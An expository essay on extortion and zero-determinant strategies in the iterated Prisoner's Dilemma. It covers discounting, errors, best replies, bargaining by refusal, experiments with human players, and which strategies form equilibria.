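The lemma makes it much easier for Bob to find his best reply to an extortioner, because he only needs to search memory-one strategies. But the simpler substitute copies what Bob does against one particular strategy of Ann's. Against a different opponent, the same complex strategy might produce quite different percentages and need a different substitute. A longer memory can help Bob find out whom he is facing, and it can also help if Ann might change her strategy in response to his.

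The lemma also gives Ann no reason to limit herself to one round of memory. Press and Dyson write that assuming memory-one players "involves no loss of generality", and the Stanford Encyclopedia draws the same conclusion, but this is true only of replies to a given memory-one strategy, not of the game as a whole. The penance rule, for example, needs a longer memory. When Ann has cooperated and Bob has defected, the players must know whether Ann was doing penance or Bob was committing a new offence, and they can't tell from the last round alone.

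### Discounting

The results so far use long-run average payoffs, in which the opening move has no weight. When future payoffs are discounted, the opening move always has some weight, which restricts extortion in two ways.

Ann has to open with defection. Otherwise, a Bob who always defects would gain from her first move and finish with more than 1, while she would finish with less. In the balance equation for discounted scores, the coefficient for mutual defection is δp4 + (1 − δ)p0, where p0 is the probability that she opens with cooperation. Extortion requires this coefficient to be zero, so p4 and p0 must both be zero. Ichinose and Masuda derive this condition, which Hilbe, Arne Traulsen and Sigmund had found in 2015.

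The discount factor also has to be high enough. The remaining probabilities become

p1 = (1 − 2φ(χ − 1))/δ

p2 = (1 − φ(4χ + 1))/δ

p3 = φ(χ + 4)/δ.

Dividing by δ makes them larger, and φ can no longer be very small, because p1 would exceed 1. But φ also can't be so large that p2 falls below 0. Some value of φ satisfies both requirements only if

δ ≥ (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1).

| Extortion factor | Lowest discount factor |
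|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.56 |

Mild extortion therefore requires more patience than severe extortion, and no extortion is possible when δ is 1/2 or below. With these payoffs, 1/2 is also the lowest δ at which constant cooperation can be an equilibrium.

Ann has to adjust her probabilities to the discount factor. At δ = 0.9, she can enforce χ = 3 by opening with defection and then using (8/9, 7/18, 7/18, 0). Against a full cooperator, the discounted scores are again 41/11 for her and 21/11 for him. If she opened with defection but kept the undiscounted strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), she would score about 3.99 and he would score 1.51, so her surplus would be almost six times his.

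Score-setting is also possible with discounting when δ is at least 1/2. It doesn't require a particular opening move, although the opening affects the score Ann imposes. One example is Breitmoser's strategy for δ = 3/5, which opens with cooperation and then uses (1, 1/3, 1/3, 0).

### Mistakes

Observation errors, in which players misread each other's moves, harm extortion more than they harm zero-determinant strategies in general. Hao and colleagues showed that zero-determinant strategies can exist despite such errors. Mamiya and Ichinose (2019), in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, then proved that these and the unconditional strategies are still the only memory-one strategies that enforce a linear relationship between the players' payoffs.

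But their equations rule out extortion in the original sense. Suppose Bob always defects and Ann occasionally mistakes a defection for cooperation. She then believes she has just exploited him, so she cooperates with probability p3. When she does, Bob exploits her. She could avoid this by setting p3 to 0, but then she would never return to cooperation after defecting, and there would be nothing to extort.

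In Mamiya and Ichinose's model, a player's payoff depends on their own move and on what they observe, so an error rate of 5% changes the expected payoffs from 5, 3, 1 and 0 to 4.8, 2.85, 1.2 and 0.15. Ann can still force a line on which her average payoff rises by three points for every point that Bob's rises. Of these lines, the one that suits her best against a constant defector gives her an average of about 3.42 to Bob's 2.06 if he always cooperates. But if he always defects, she averages about 1.17 to his 1.31, so she can no longer guarantee that she will do at least as well as he does.

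Mistakes in carrying out a move cause the same problem. If Ann might accidentally cooperate after mutual defection, her effective p4 is above 0, and a player who always defects scores higher than she does.

### What "dominate" means in the title

Without errors or discounting, an extortioner never averages less than the opponent. The two payoffs in any round total at least 2, so the players' averages can't both be below 1. On Ann's line, both averages are therefore at least 1, and her surplus is at least as large as Bob's.

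Press and Dyson's title describes strategies that "dominate any evolutionary opponent", but it uses "dominate" in the everyday sense, comparing Ann's score with Bob's. In game theory, dominance compares Ann's score with what her other strategies would have earned. Extortion is not dominant in this sense. Against tit for tat, Ann averages 1 by extorting and 3 by always cooperating. Against a player who always cooperates, she averages 3.73 by extorting with χ = 3 and 5 by always defecting.

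Never falling behind an opponent is also easy in this game, because always defect has the same property. Shulman made a related criticism of commentators who took the paper to show that selfishness beats tit for tat. Tit for tat never outscores its opponent in a match. It did well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments because it had many high-scoring matches with other cooperative strategies. Extortioners outscore their opponents in individual matches, but these matches tend to be low-scoring.

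A strategy can win many matches and still have a low total score, as Stewart and Plotkin's tournament shows. Shulman reports that an extortion strategy with χ = 2 won the second-highest number of matches but had the second-lowest total score. Always defect won the most matches and had the lowest score.

The title also uses "evolutionary" in a special sense, to describe a single player who keeps adjusting their strategy to raise their own score without considering why the opponent behaves as they do. Sigmund and Nowak objected that such a player adapts but doesn't evolve, because evolution requires a population. In a population, a successful extortion strategy becomes more common, so its users meet each other more often.

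## What is the best reply to an extortioner?

If Ann has permanently fixed her four probabilities, Bob does best by cooperating in every round, even though she takes most of the gains. If she is watching her score and might offer better terms, he may do better to defect for a while first.

### A fixed extortioner

Suppose Ann always uses the strategy with χ = 3, (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). This forces their average payoffs to satisfy A − 1 = 3(B − 1), so Bob can raise his own average by one point only by raising hers by three. If he cares only about his own payoff, her larger gain doesn't matter to him.

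| Bob's reply | Share of rounds in which he cooperates | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | None | 1 |
| Tit for tat | Almost none in the long run | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 39% | 16/11, or about 1.45 |
| Always cooperate | All | 21/11, or about 1.91 |

*Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) gives the pattern of play behind the third row. With these strategies, Ann and Bob never settle into mutual cooperation, because after mutual defection Bob always cooperates and Ann never does. In the long run, Ann exploits Bob in 13 rounds out of 33, Bob exploits Ann in 7, and both defect in the other 13. Bob's average payoff is therefore (7 × 5 + 13 × 1)/33 = 16/11.

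No strategy, however complicated, earns Bob more than always cooperating. In every cell of the payoff table, three times Ann's payoff plus twice Bob's is at most 15, so their average payoffs A and B satisfy 3A + 2B ≤ 15. On Ann's line, A = 3B − 2, so B is at most 21/11. Bob reaches this limit by always cooperating, because the sum is exactly 15 in both cells where he cooperates.

By the same argument, Bob's best possible surplus for other extortion factors χ is 10/(2 + 3χ). It shrinks as χ rises but stays above zero, so a fixed extortioner doesn't drive Bob to defect. Press and Dyson call the game "dilemma-free" for him because he no longer gains by defecting.

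### Finding the reply by trial and error

Bob might not know what Ann is doing. Suppose he has always defected, cooperates once, and then goes back to defecting. He gets 0 instead of 1 in the round where he cooperates. Ann cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26, and each time she cooperates while he defects, she cooperates again with probability 1/2. On average, his one attempt leads to 7/13 of a round in which he earns 5 instead of 1. That gains him 28/13 points, which leaves him about 1.15 points ahead after subtracting the point he lost by cooperating.

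Press and Dyson simulated a player facing an extortioner with χ = 5. The player starts from constant defection and keeps making small changes that raise his score. His route depends on how easily he can change each of his four probabilities, so they plotted ten versions with different assumptions about this. In all ten, the scores rose to the highest values the line allows, 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the player. Many further runs ended the same way, but they had no proof that the player could never get stuck at a lower score.

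*The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Chen and Zinger, 2014) proves that every adapting path, a smooth series of changes to Bob's strategy along which his score always rises, leads to the maximum scores for both players. Raising any one of his four probabilities of cooperating never lowers his score, whatever the other three are, so he can't get stuck at a lower local maximum. Bob can reach the maximum without becoming an unconditional cooperator. He only needs to cooperate after every round in which he cooperated, because once he has started, the other two probabilities no longer apply.

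The theorem assumes that Ann keeps her strategy fixed and that the two scores rise together under it. It also assumes that Bob doesn't stop while he could still improve his score, or slow down so much that he never reaches his best score. The payoffs must satisfy 2P < S + T < 2R, which the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 do.

Without the condition on P, a constant defector might not reach full cooperation by small steps. Suppose the payoffs were 5, 4, 3 and 0, so that mutual defection was nearly as good as mutual cooperation. Against an extortioner with χ = 3, a constant defector who tried cooperating once would lose 3 points and gain only 22/9 later. Full cooperation would still be his best reply, but the first step toward it would lower his score.

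*Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021) extends the theorem to discounted payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the theorem holds for every discount factor δ above 1/2 at which Ann's strategy exists. Bob's probability of opening with cooperation affects his score differently from his other four probabilities. Raising it can lower his score at first, but raises his score once he has become cooperative enough in later rounds.

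These theorems assume that Bob can tell, despite the randomness in Ann's moves, whether a small change has helped.

He also has to know that he is facing an extortioner. Glynatsi and Knight (2019), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, show that a player's score against an arbitrary memory-one opponent can have several peaks, so a player who improves his strategy in small steps may end up at one that isn't the highest. They also looked for the single strategy that scored best against two randomly chosen opponents. In all 152 trials, a strategy that also remembered the opponent's first two moves did at least as well as the best memory-one strategy, and it often did better, probably because the extra memory helped it tell the two opponents apart.

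### An extortioner who might give way

Press and Dyson contrast an "evolutionary" player, who adapts to Ann, with a player who has a "theory of mind" and thinks of her as having chosen a strategy that she could change in response to what he does. Glynatsi and Knight use the term instead for a player who knows how the opponent behaves and adapts to it. By that definition, a victim who works out that he should submit also has a theory of mind.

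Press and Dyson compare the situation of a victim who thinks Ann might change her strategy to the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues studied experimentally in 1982. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If he rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, but people often turn down offers they consider unfair. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann makes an offer by choosing χ, and Bob rejects it by defecting.

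Press and Dyson's advice to Ann depends on what kind of victim Bob is. If he merely adapts, she can leave her strategy running unattended. If he has a theory of mind, she should watch for signs that he is refusing, and she may then have to lower χ, perhaps to 1. Bob can refuse in the hope of better terms, but if Ann isn't watching, he only hurts himself.

The ultimatum game usually ends after one offer, so a rejection can't bring a better one. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Bob can refuse for ten rounds, see what happens, and then change his mind. A selfish player can rationally accept a loss now if it leads to better terms later. William Poundstone, in his commentary on Press and Dyson, wrote that game theory rules out hurting yourself to punish someone else, but this applies to a selfish responder facing a single, final offer.

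The theorems about extortion don't cover this kind of bargaining. A commenter called Kindly made this point on LessWrong, under teageegeepea's (2012) post *"Extortionate" strategy beats tit-for-tat in iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. If Ann plans to switch strategies after 100 disappointing rounds, she is playing a different strategy with a 100-round memory, not an extortion strategy. The proof that Bob should fully cooperate applies only if Ann never changes her probabilities, in which case Bob can't bargain with her.

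### How long is refusal worth it?

Suppose Bob refuses from the first round. An extortioner who discounts the future opens with defection and never cooperates after mutual defection, so both players earn 1 a round while he holds out. If Ann gives way after k rounds and both cooperate from then on, Bob's score is

(1 − δᵏ) + 3δᵏ = 1 + 2δᵏ.

Accepting extortion at χ = 3 would give him 21/11. Refusing is at least as good if

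1 + 2δᵏ ≥ 21/11, which means δᵏ ≥ 5/11.

At δ = 0.99, Bob can defect for up to 78 rounds without ending up worse off. For other extortion factors χ, he can defect for k rounds if δᵏ ≥ 5/(2 + 3χ).

| Extortion factor | Bob's score if he accepts | Longest worthwhile refusal at δ = 0.9 | Longest worthwhile refusal at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 4 rounds | 46 rounds |
| 3 | 1.91 | 7 rounds | 78 rounds |
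| 5 | 1.59 | 11 rounds | 121 rounds |
| 10 | 1.31 | 17 rounds | 184 rounds |

A greedier extortioner gives Bob more reason to refuse, because he has less to lose by refusing and more to gain if she gives in.

These figures assume that Bob is certain she will give way. Suppose instead that he plans to hold out for k rounds and then submit if nothing has changed, and that he thinks Ann will give way at that point with probability r. With χ = 3, the plan is worthwhile if

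r ≥ (5/6)(1/δᵏ − 1).

At δ = 0.99, he needs only a 9% chance of success to justify testing Ann's resolve by refusing for 10 rounds. The required chance rises to 29% for 30 rounds and 99% for 78.

If the players care only about their long-run averages, Bob can refuse to submit for any finite number of rounds without lowering his payoff. He could defect for a million rounds and then submit, and he would still average 21/11. He therefore can't use long-run averages to decide when to stop refusing.

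While Bob refuses, Ann loses 30/11 points a round compared with successful extortion, three times what Bob loses compared with accepting it. She would score 3 by giving way at once, and 1 + (30/11)δᵏ by holding out for k rounds until Bob submits, so holding out is better only if δᵏ is above 11/15. At δ = 0.99 she should hold out for at most 30 rounds, even if she is sure that he will then submit. Bob would still benefit from holding out more than twice as long if he were equally sure that Ann would give way. This favours him if both players are free to change their minds, but Ann can reverse the advantage if she can commit herself or has a reputation for never giving way.

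Refusal is rational for Bob only if he believes that Ann cares about her own payoff and can change her strategy. He must also believe that she will recognise his defection as a refusal, because a player who was never going to cooperate would also defect, and she would gain nothing by offering such a player fair terms. Finally, he must expect the fair terms to last once he starts cooperating.

Defection is then Bob's tactic for bargaining for mutual cooperation on better terms, and it makes sense only if the defection ends. If he expected to defect forever, he would do better to accept even a very greedy extortioner's terms.

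### Refusing without defecting every round

Bob can also put pressure on Ann without giving up all cooperation. Chen and Fu studied what they call "unbending" strategies, which are fixed strategies against which an extortioner's own score falls when she raises χ. If she adjusts χ to earn as much as possible, she ends up offering an even split.

The generous strategy (1, 9/16, 1/2, 1/8) is one example. If Bob uses it, his average payoff always falls short of 3 by twice as much as Ann's. This relation is a line, and Ann's strategy imposes another, so the players' average payoffs are where the two lines cross.

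| Ann's extortion factor | Ann's average if Bob always cooperates | Ann's average if Bob is generous | Bob's average if he is generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

By being generous in this sense, Bob makes it unprofitable for Ann to ask for more, whereas always cooperating would reward her for it. At χ = 3, he earns about half a point less per round than he would by always cooperating, while constant defection would earn him 0.91 less. Ann doesn't have to understand his strategy, only notice that she earns more when she asks for less.

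But if Ann never changes χ, Bob keeps taking this loss and gains nothing from it. In Chen and Zinger's theorem, Ann's strategy is fixed and Bob adapts until he cooperates on her terms. Chen and Fu's result reverses these roles, with Ann adapting to a fixed Bob until she treats him fairly. Neither result establishes which player should stay fixed.

### People against extortion programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg played 60 rounds against computer programs. The students knew there would be many rounds, but not how many. The experimenters didn't tell them whether the opponent was a person or a program. Payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, or ten cents per point in the usual numbers.

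Each student faced one of four programs. The strong extortion program used χ = 3 and the mild one χ = 1.5. The two generous programs bore a larger share than the student of any shortfall from the mutual cooperation payoff, in the same proportions.

| Program | Students | Program's average, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 1.92 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 2.08 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 2.35 |
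| Strong generosity | 16 | 2.37 |

The extortion programs outscored their opponents, as they must in theory, but they earned less than the generous programs. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortion programs and in 67.7% against the generous ones. The strong extortion program would have earned about 3.7 points a round against a student who always cooperated, almost twice what it actually earned.

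Students' cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Their cooperation with the extortion programs rose from 30.3% to 39.7%, which could have been due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion programs never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing generous programs.

Hilbe and colleagues estimate that when a student resisted the strong extortion program by cooperating ten percentage points less, the student lost 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9 cents. The ratio of these losses, about 2.6, is close to the 3 that the program was designed to enforce.

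Slow learning could explain low cooperation in general, since the programs' moves were partly random and hard to predict. It doesn't easily explain why students learned to cooperate with the generous programs but not with the extortion programs, because the money at stake was similar. Over a long game, switching from constant defection to constant cooperation would raise a student's average payoff from 1 to 1.91 against strong extortion, and from 2.23 to 3 against strong generosity.

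Fairness is one possible reason for the difference. Students who cooperated fully with a generous program earned the most they could and also got an equal split, while against an extortion program they had to choose between earning the most and splitting equally. More than half of the students wrote afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. Many may also simply have been reciprocating. Students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise, and a player who reciprocates will cooperate less with an extortioner without deciding to punish it.

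McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, reanalysed these data. In the first three rounds, students cooperated about 31% of the time with both strong programs. In the last three, they cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous program and 33.3% with the extortion program. The paper also simulated learners who changed strategy only when it raised their own payoff, and these learned to cooperate with both programs. Simulated learners who tried to raise the total payoff but also to limit inequality did not learn to cooperate fully with the extortion program, which matches the students' behaviour.

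### When people know it is a machine

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students at Zhejiang University, using the same strong extortion and strong generosity programs and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. But this time they told half the students that they were playing a fixed computer program, and the rest only that they had a fixed opponent. They also had some games last at least 500 rounds instead of 60. Each combination of program, length and information had 32 students.

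| What students knew | Length | Program with the higher score | Cooperation with the extortion program over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was a program | 500 rounds | Extortion | Rose |
| It was a program | 60 rounds | No significant difference | No clear trend |
| Only that the opponent was fixed | 500 rounds | Generosity | Fell |
| Only that the opponent was fixed | 60 rounds | Generosity | No clear trend |

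In the long games against a known program, students cooperated with the extortion program in 56.3% of the first 100 rounds and 75.7% of the last 100. Over the whole game, they cooperated about equally often with the extortion program (68.4%) and the generous one (64.5%). The extortion program averaged 2.94 points a round, 30% more than the generous program's 2.26. Part of this gap arose because students still defected against the generous program about a third of the time, which lowered its score a lot and their own only a little.

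An average of 2.94 is slightly below the 3 that two steady cooperators earn. Half of the extortion programs exceeded 3, and in the last 60 rounds their average was 3.13. Extortion therefore eventually earned slightly more than mutual cooperation, but only after hundreds of rounds.

The two experiments are consistent. In the condition most like the 2014 experiment, with 60 rounds and no mention of a program, Wang and colleagues also found that generosity earned more. Extortion earned more only when students both had time to learn and knew they faced a machine. When they had more time but weren't told, the extortion program did worse, because they cooperated less and less.

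This fits Press and Dyson's distinction. Someone who knows that the opponent is a fixed program can't hope to win better terms, so cooperating is the best reply. Someone who may be facing a person might keep refusing in the hope of a concession that never comes. But people may also care less about fairness when the other side is a machine, and the instructions didn't separate this effect from that of knowing the opponent's strategy is fixed. Wang and colleagues ask whether people would treat a human with a fixed strategy as they treat a computer, a comparison their experiment didn't make.

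McAvoy and colleagues write that the gap in cooperation between extortion and generosity disappears when people know they face a computer. In Wang and colleagues' data, it disappeared only in the 500-round games. In the 60-round games, students who knew they faced a computer still cooperated significantly more with generous strategies than with extortionate ones, so some of the resistance to extortion seems to come from slow learning.

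### People extorting people

These experiments don't show whether refusal works, because a program can't give way. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) had 102 students in Kiel play each other in pairs for 49 rounds, with the same payoffs in cents as in 2014. In 15 pairs, there was no bonus. In 18 pairs, one randomly chosen player would get an extra €10 for earning at least 10% more than the partner. In the other 18, either player could win this bonus.

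| Bonus for beating the partner | Rounds in which a player cooperated | Rounds of mutual defection | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 24% | 23.1 cents |
| For one player | 35% | 46% | 18.9 cents |
| For whichever player won | 35% | 45% | 19.0 cents |

In pairs without a bonus, Becks and Milinski found no sign of extortion and judged that nine players had behaved like generous strategists. With a bonus, they classed 19 players as extortion-like. These players' partners often defected, which cost both sides money. If the partners were hoping for better terms, they didn't get them, as the extortion-like players were no more likely to return cooperation in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. Those who had been chosen for the bonus became less likely to do so.

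The bonus explains much of this stubbornness. Spread over 49 rounds, €10 is about 20 cents a round, as much as the gain from replacing mutual defection with mutual cooperation. A player competing for it was no longer playing an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and had good reason to keep extorting while the other player refused to cooperate. The extortion-like players earned more than the generous players in the other condition only because of the bonus; their game earnings alone were lower. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how long an extortioner would hold out for the game's payoffs alone.

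The evidence that these players were extortioners is also fairly loose. Becks and Milinski selected them partly for earning at least 10% more than their partners, and acknowledge that the players' behaviour was not extortion in the strict sense.

Refusal is less attractive when the extortioner can replace the victim. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, gave one player in each group the power to replace a co-player. They classed 13 of the 29 players with this power as extortioners. The extortioners cooperated in 37.1% of rounds, while their co-players cooperated in 59.2%. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents a round and their victims earned 16.1 cents, while powerful players who didn't extort earned 22.1 cents.

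Victims also need to see what they are being offered. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) used a related game in which only one side can gain by extortion. The other side does best to cooperate if it expects cooperation at least a quarter of the time. Players met a new partner in every round, so a potential victim had to judge each partner by their record with others.

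Some victims saw only their partner's last move, while others saw how often the partner had cooperated in all earlier rounds. When victims saw only the last move, none of the 27 potential extortioners averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. When victims saw the cooperation rate, 10 of 29 did, and in a version where players submitted their strategies in advance, 17 of 29 did. To a victim who sees only the last move, an extortioner who cooperates three-quarters of the time looks like an ordinary defector after any round in which they defect. The longer record lets the victim see that the unequal offer is still worth accepting.

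## Must two rational players extort each other into mutual defection?

If one player extorts and the other gives in, the extortioner does well. Young asks what happens when both players know how extortion works. To answer this, he uses DaMD strategies, which always defect after mutual defection (p4 = 0), and in particular the extortive ones, for which p2 + p3 < 1.

Ann and Bob both know that no opponent can outscore a player who uses an extortive DaMD strategy. In Young's words, each "must conclude that the other rational player" will choose such a strategy, so each chooses one too. After their first round of mutual defection, neither ever cooperates again, and both average a payoff of 1 per round. Young takes mutual defection to be the equilibrium for rational players in the infinitely repeated game, as it is in a game with one round or a known number of rounds.

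He is mostly right about what these strategies do to each other. It is much less clear that rational players would choose them.

### What happens when both players use one

The claim that nobody can outscore Ann follows from the balance equation, which says that she must switch to defection as often as she switches back. With p4 = 0, it becomes

v3p3 = v1(1 − p1) + v2(1 − p2).

Suppose p3 is positive and p2 + p3 is at most 1. Then 1 − p2 is at least p3, so the right side is at least v2p3, and v3 must be at least v2. This means Ann exploits Bob at least as often as he exploits her, so her average payoff is at least as high as his.

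*Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wang and Lin, 2017) proved that no other memory-one strategies have this property. A memory-one strategy never loses in the long run if and only if p4 = 0 and p2 + p3 ≤ 1, apart from a few borderline cases such as Repeat, (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats its opening move forever. Always defect, tit for tat, grim trigger and every extortion strategy meet both conditions.

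Two extortioners in Press and Dyson's strict sense always end in mutual defection. If both use the χ = 3 strategy, (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), and cooperate in the first round, they reach permanent mutual defection after about seven rounds on average.

Grim trigger, (1, 0, 0, 0), is an exception in the wider class. It is extortive by Young's definition, because p4 is 0 and p2 + p3 is 0, but two grim-trigger players who open with cooperation never defect, and average 3. Young's derivation excludes such pairs by requiring a particular determinant to be nonzero, though his summary table omits that requirement.

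### Would either player want to switch?

Mutual defection is an equilibrium only if neither player can average more than 1 by changing strategy alone. To test this, suppose Ann uses a strategy with p4 = 0 and Bob can reply however he likes. His surplus over 1 is

B − 1 = 2v1 + 4v2 − v3.

Multiplying by p3 and using the balance equation to replace v3p3 gives

p3(B − 1) = v1[2p3 − (1 − p1)] + v2[4p3 − (1 − p2)].

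If p3 is positive, Bob can't average more than 1 as long as neither bracket is positive:

2p3 ≤ 1 − p1 and 4p3 ≤ 1 − p2.

For general payoffs, the conditions are p3(R − P) ≤ (1 − p1)(P − S) and p3(T − P) ≤ (1 − p2)(P − S). Stewart and Plotkin (2014) derived them by a different method in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*. If p3 is 0, both conditions always hold, but Ann defects forever if she opens with defection.

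Each condition rules out one tempting reply. The first makes it unprofitable for Bob to always cooperate. If he does, then on average Ann's spells of cooperation last 1/(1 − p1) rounds and her spells of defection last 1/p3. Compared with mutual defection, he gains 2 points in each round when she cooperates and loses 1 in each round when she defects.

The second makes it unprofitable for Bob to cooperate after mutual defection and defect after every other outcome. Bob loses 1 point each time he cooperates. With probability p3, Ann responds by cooperating, and he then exploits her for an average of 1/(1 − p2) rounds, gaining 4 points in each.

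| Ann's strategy | 2p3 | 1 − p1 | 4p3 | 1 − p2 | Bob's average if he always cooperates | Mutual defection stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion with χ = 3 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 1.08 | 0.50 | 1.91 | No |
| (3/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.50 | No |
| (1/2, 0, 1/4, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes, just |
| (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Yes |
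| Always defect | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The strategy in the second row is Young's own example of an extortive strategy, and it fails both conditions. He calculates that an opponent who cooperates with probability ε in every round averages 3/(3 − ε) against it, so one who always defects averages 1 and one who always cooperates averages 3/2. If both players use this strategy and have settled into mutual defection, either can gain half a point a round by cooperating from then on.

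His simulation shows the same thing. A "naive" opponent starts from constant defection and cooperates increasingly over 1,000 rounds. The opponent's score rises from 1 to 1.5, while the extortioner's rises from 1 to 4. Young doubts that such an unequal outcome would last, because the naive player may learn, become rational and adopt an extortive strategy too. But extorting back would bring the player's own score back to 1, which makes sense only as a way to bargain for better terms.

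Every extortion strategy with a finite χ fails the first condition. Substituting the extortion formulas gives 2φ(χ + 4) on the left and 2φ(χ − 1) on the right, so the left side is always larger by 10φ. The failure doesn't depend on these particular payoffs. An extortioner's surplus is a multiple of the victim's, so she can profit only if he does, and she has to leave him some reason to cooperate. As χ grows without limit, with φ as large as possible, the strategy approaches (1/2, 0, 1/4, 0), which holds Bob's payoff to exactly 1 and passes with the two sides equal.

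Stingier strategies, such as (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0), do meet both conditions. A player who uses this one returns to cooperation so rarely that Bob loses by trying to encourage cooperation. If the first three probabilities are equally likely to take any value, about a fifth of Young's extortive class meets both conditions. Two players who use such strategies, even different ones, are in equilibrium once they have settled into mutual defection.

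But these strategies don't work for extortion. If Ann uses (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0), Bob does best by letting play settle into mutual defection, so she gets only 1 from a self-interested opponent. To get more, she has to let him benefit from cooperating, and then mutual defection is no longer stable. The one exception is the borderline case, in which Bob neither gains nor loses by cooperating. Otherwise, a strategy can be profitable against a self-interested opponent or make mutual defection stable, but not both. Young uses the first property to explain why rational players would choose extortion and the second to explain why they would stay in the mutual defection that results.

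What remains is the older result that two players who always defect are in equilibrium, which doesn't depend on extortion.

### Cooperation passes the same test

Young thinks rational players can escape the equilibrium at mutual defection, where each earns 1. He describes a "reciprocal" DaMD strategy with p1 = 1, p4 = 0 and p2 + p3 = 1, which forces the two players' average payoffs to be equal. If both players start with this strategy, they can earn 3 each, and he suggests they could then let a random number generator play on for them.

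These strategies are equilibria when both players open with cooperation. The two players' average payoffs stay equal, so neither can exceed 3, and neither player can gain by switching strategy. Akin had already proved this for the same family, which he describes as mixtures of tit for tat and Repeat.

Pure Repeat has to be left out, although it meets Young's conditions. If Ann uses it and opens with cooperation, she cooperates forever, and Bob can earn 5 a round by defecting.

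Akin also found the general conditions for a memory-one strategy to support full cooperation. The strategy must continue mutual cooperation, so p1 = 1. The balance equation then gives

(1 − p2)(B − 3) = v3[2p3 − 3(1 − p2)] + v4[2p4 − 2(1 − p2)].

Bob can't average more than 3 if neither bracket is positive, which means

2p3 ≤ 3(1 − p2) and p4 ≤ 1 − p2.

Repeat is again the exception, because it makes both sides of the equation zero whatever Bob earns. Tit for tat and grim trigger meet both conditions easily. Always cooperating fails them, because a player who never responds to defection gives the other player a reason to defect.

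When both inequalities are strict, Akin calls the strategy "good", because Bob can then earn 3 only if Ann does too. Win-stay, lose-shift satisfies the second inequality only with equality. A constant defector averages 3 against it, the same as a cooperator would, but the player using it averages 0.5.

Grim trigger is a problem for Young's conclusion. It supports mutual cooperation if both players open by cooperating and mutual defection if both open by defecting. So even if rational players did have to choose from his extortive class, they could choose grim trigger and cooperate forever.

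He could reply that such cooperation is fragile. When p4 is 0 for both players, they can't get out of mutual defection once a mistake has led them into it. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* reports that when mistakes are rare but possible, tit for tat cooperates with itself half the time and grim trigger almost never.

The other reciprocal strategies have the same weakness. Two players who use (1, 1/2, 1/2, 0) and occasionally make mistakes spend about half their time in mutual cooperation and half in mutual defection, for an average payoff of 2. Either could get close to 3 by always cooperating, so the pair is no longer an equilibrium. Stewart and Plotkin, who allow for rare mistakes, exclude every strategy with both p1 = 1 and p4 = 0 for a similar reason.

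But cooperation doesn't depend on those strategies. The generous strategy (1, 9/16, 1/2, 1/8) meets both of Akin's conditions by a margin, and its user sometimes cooperates after mutual defection. If two players using it fall into mutual defection, they return to steady cooperation after about ten rounds on average. Two players with reciprocal DaMD strategies would need to agree on a fresh start to escape it.

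Akin recommends a generous strategy against an extortioner too. If Bob plays one and the game is long enough, the extortioner can estimate his probabilities of cooperating from his moves, and see that she will get 3 if she cooperates steadily and less if she doesn't.

### Four kinds of equilibrium

The case for mutual defection as the rational outcome would be stronger if there were no other equilibria. Stewart and Plotkin classified all the memory-one strategies that are best replies to themselves, for any symmetric game with two players and two moves. McAvoy and colleagues restate the result as four kinds of equilibrium. They are as follows for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, leaving out Repeat.

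| Kind | Conditions | Each player's average | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | p1 = 1, 2p3 ≤ 3(1 − p2), p4 ≤ 1 − p2 | 3 | (1, 9/16, 1/2, 1/8) |
| Alternating | p2 = 0, p3 = 1, p1 ≤ 0.8, p4 ≤ 0.6 | 2.5 | (0.5, 0, 1, 0.5) |
| Defecting | p4 = 0, 2p3 ≤ 1 − p1, 4p3 ≤ 1 − p2 | 1 | Always defect |
| Score-setting | The probabilities fix the other player's average at K | K, from 1 to 3 | (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4), with K = 2 |

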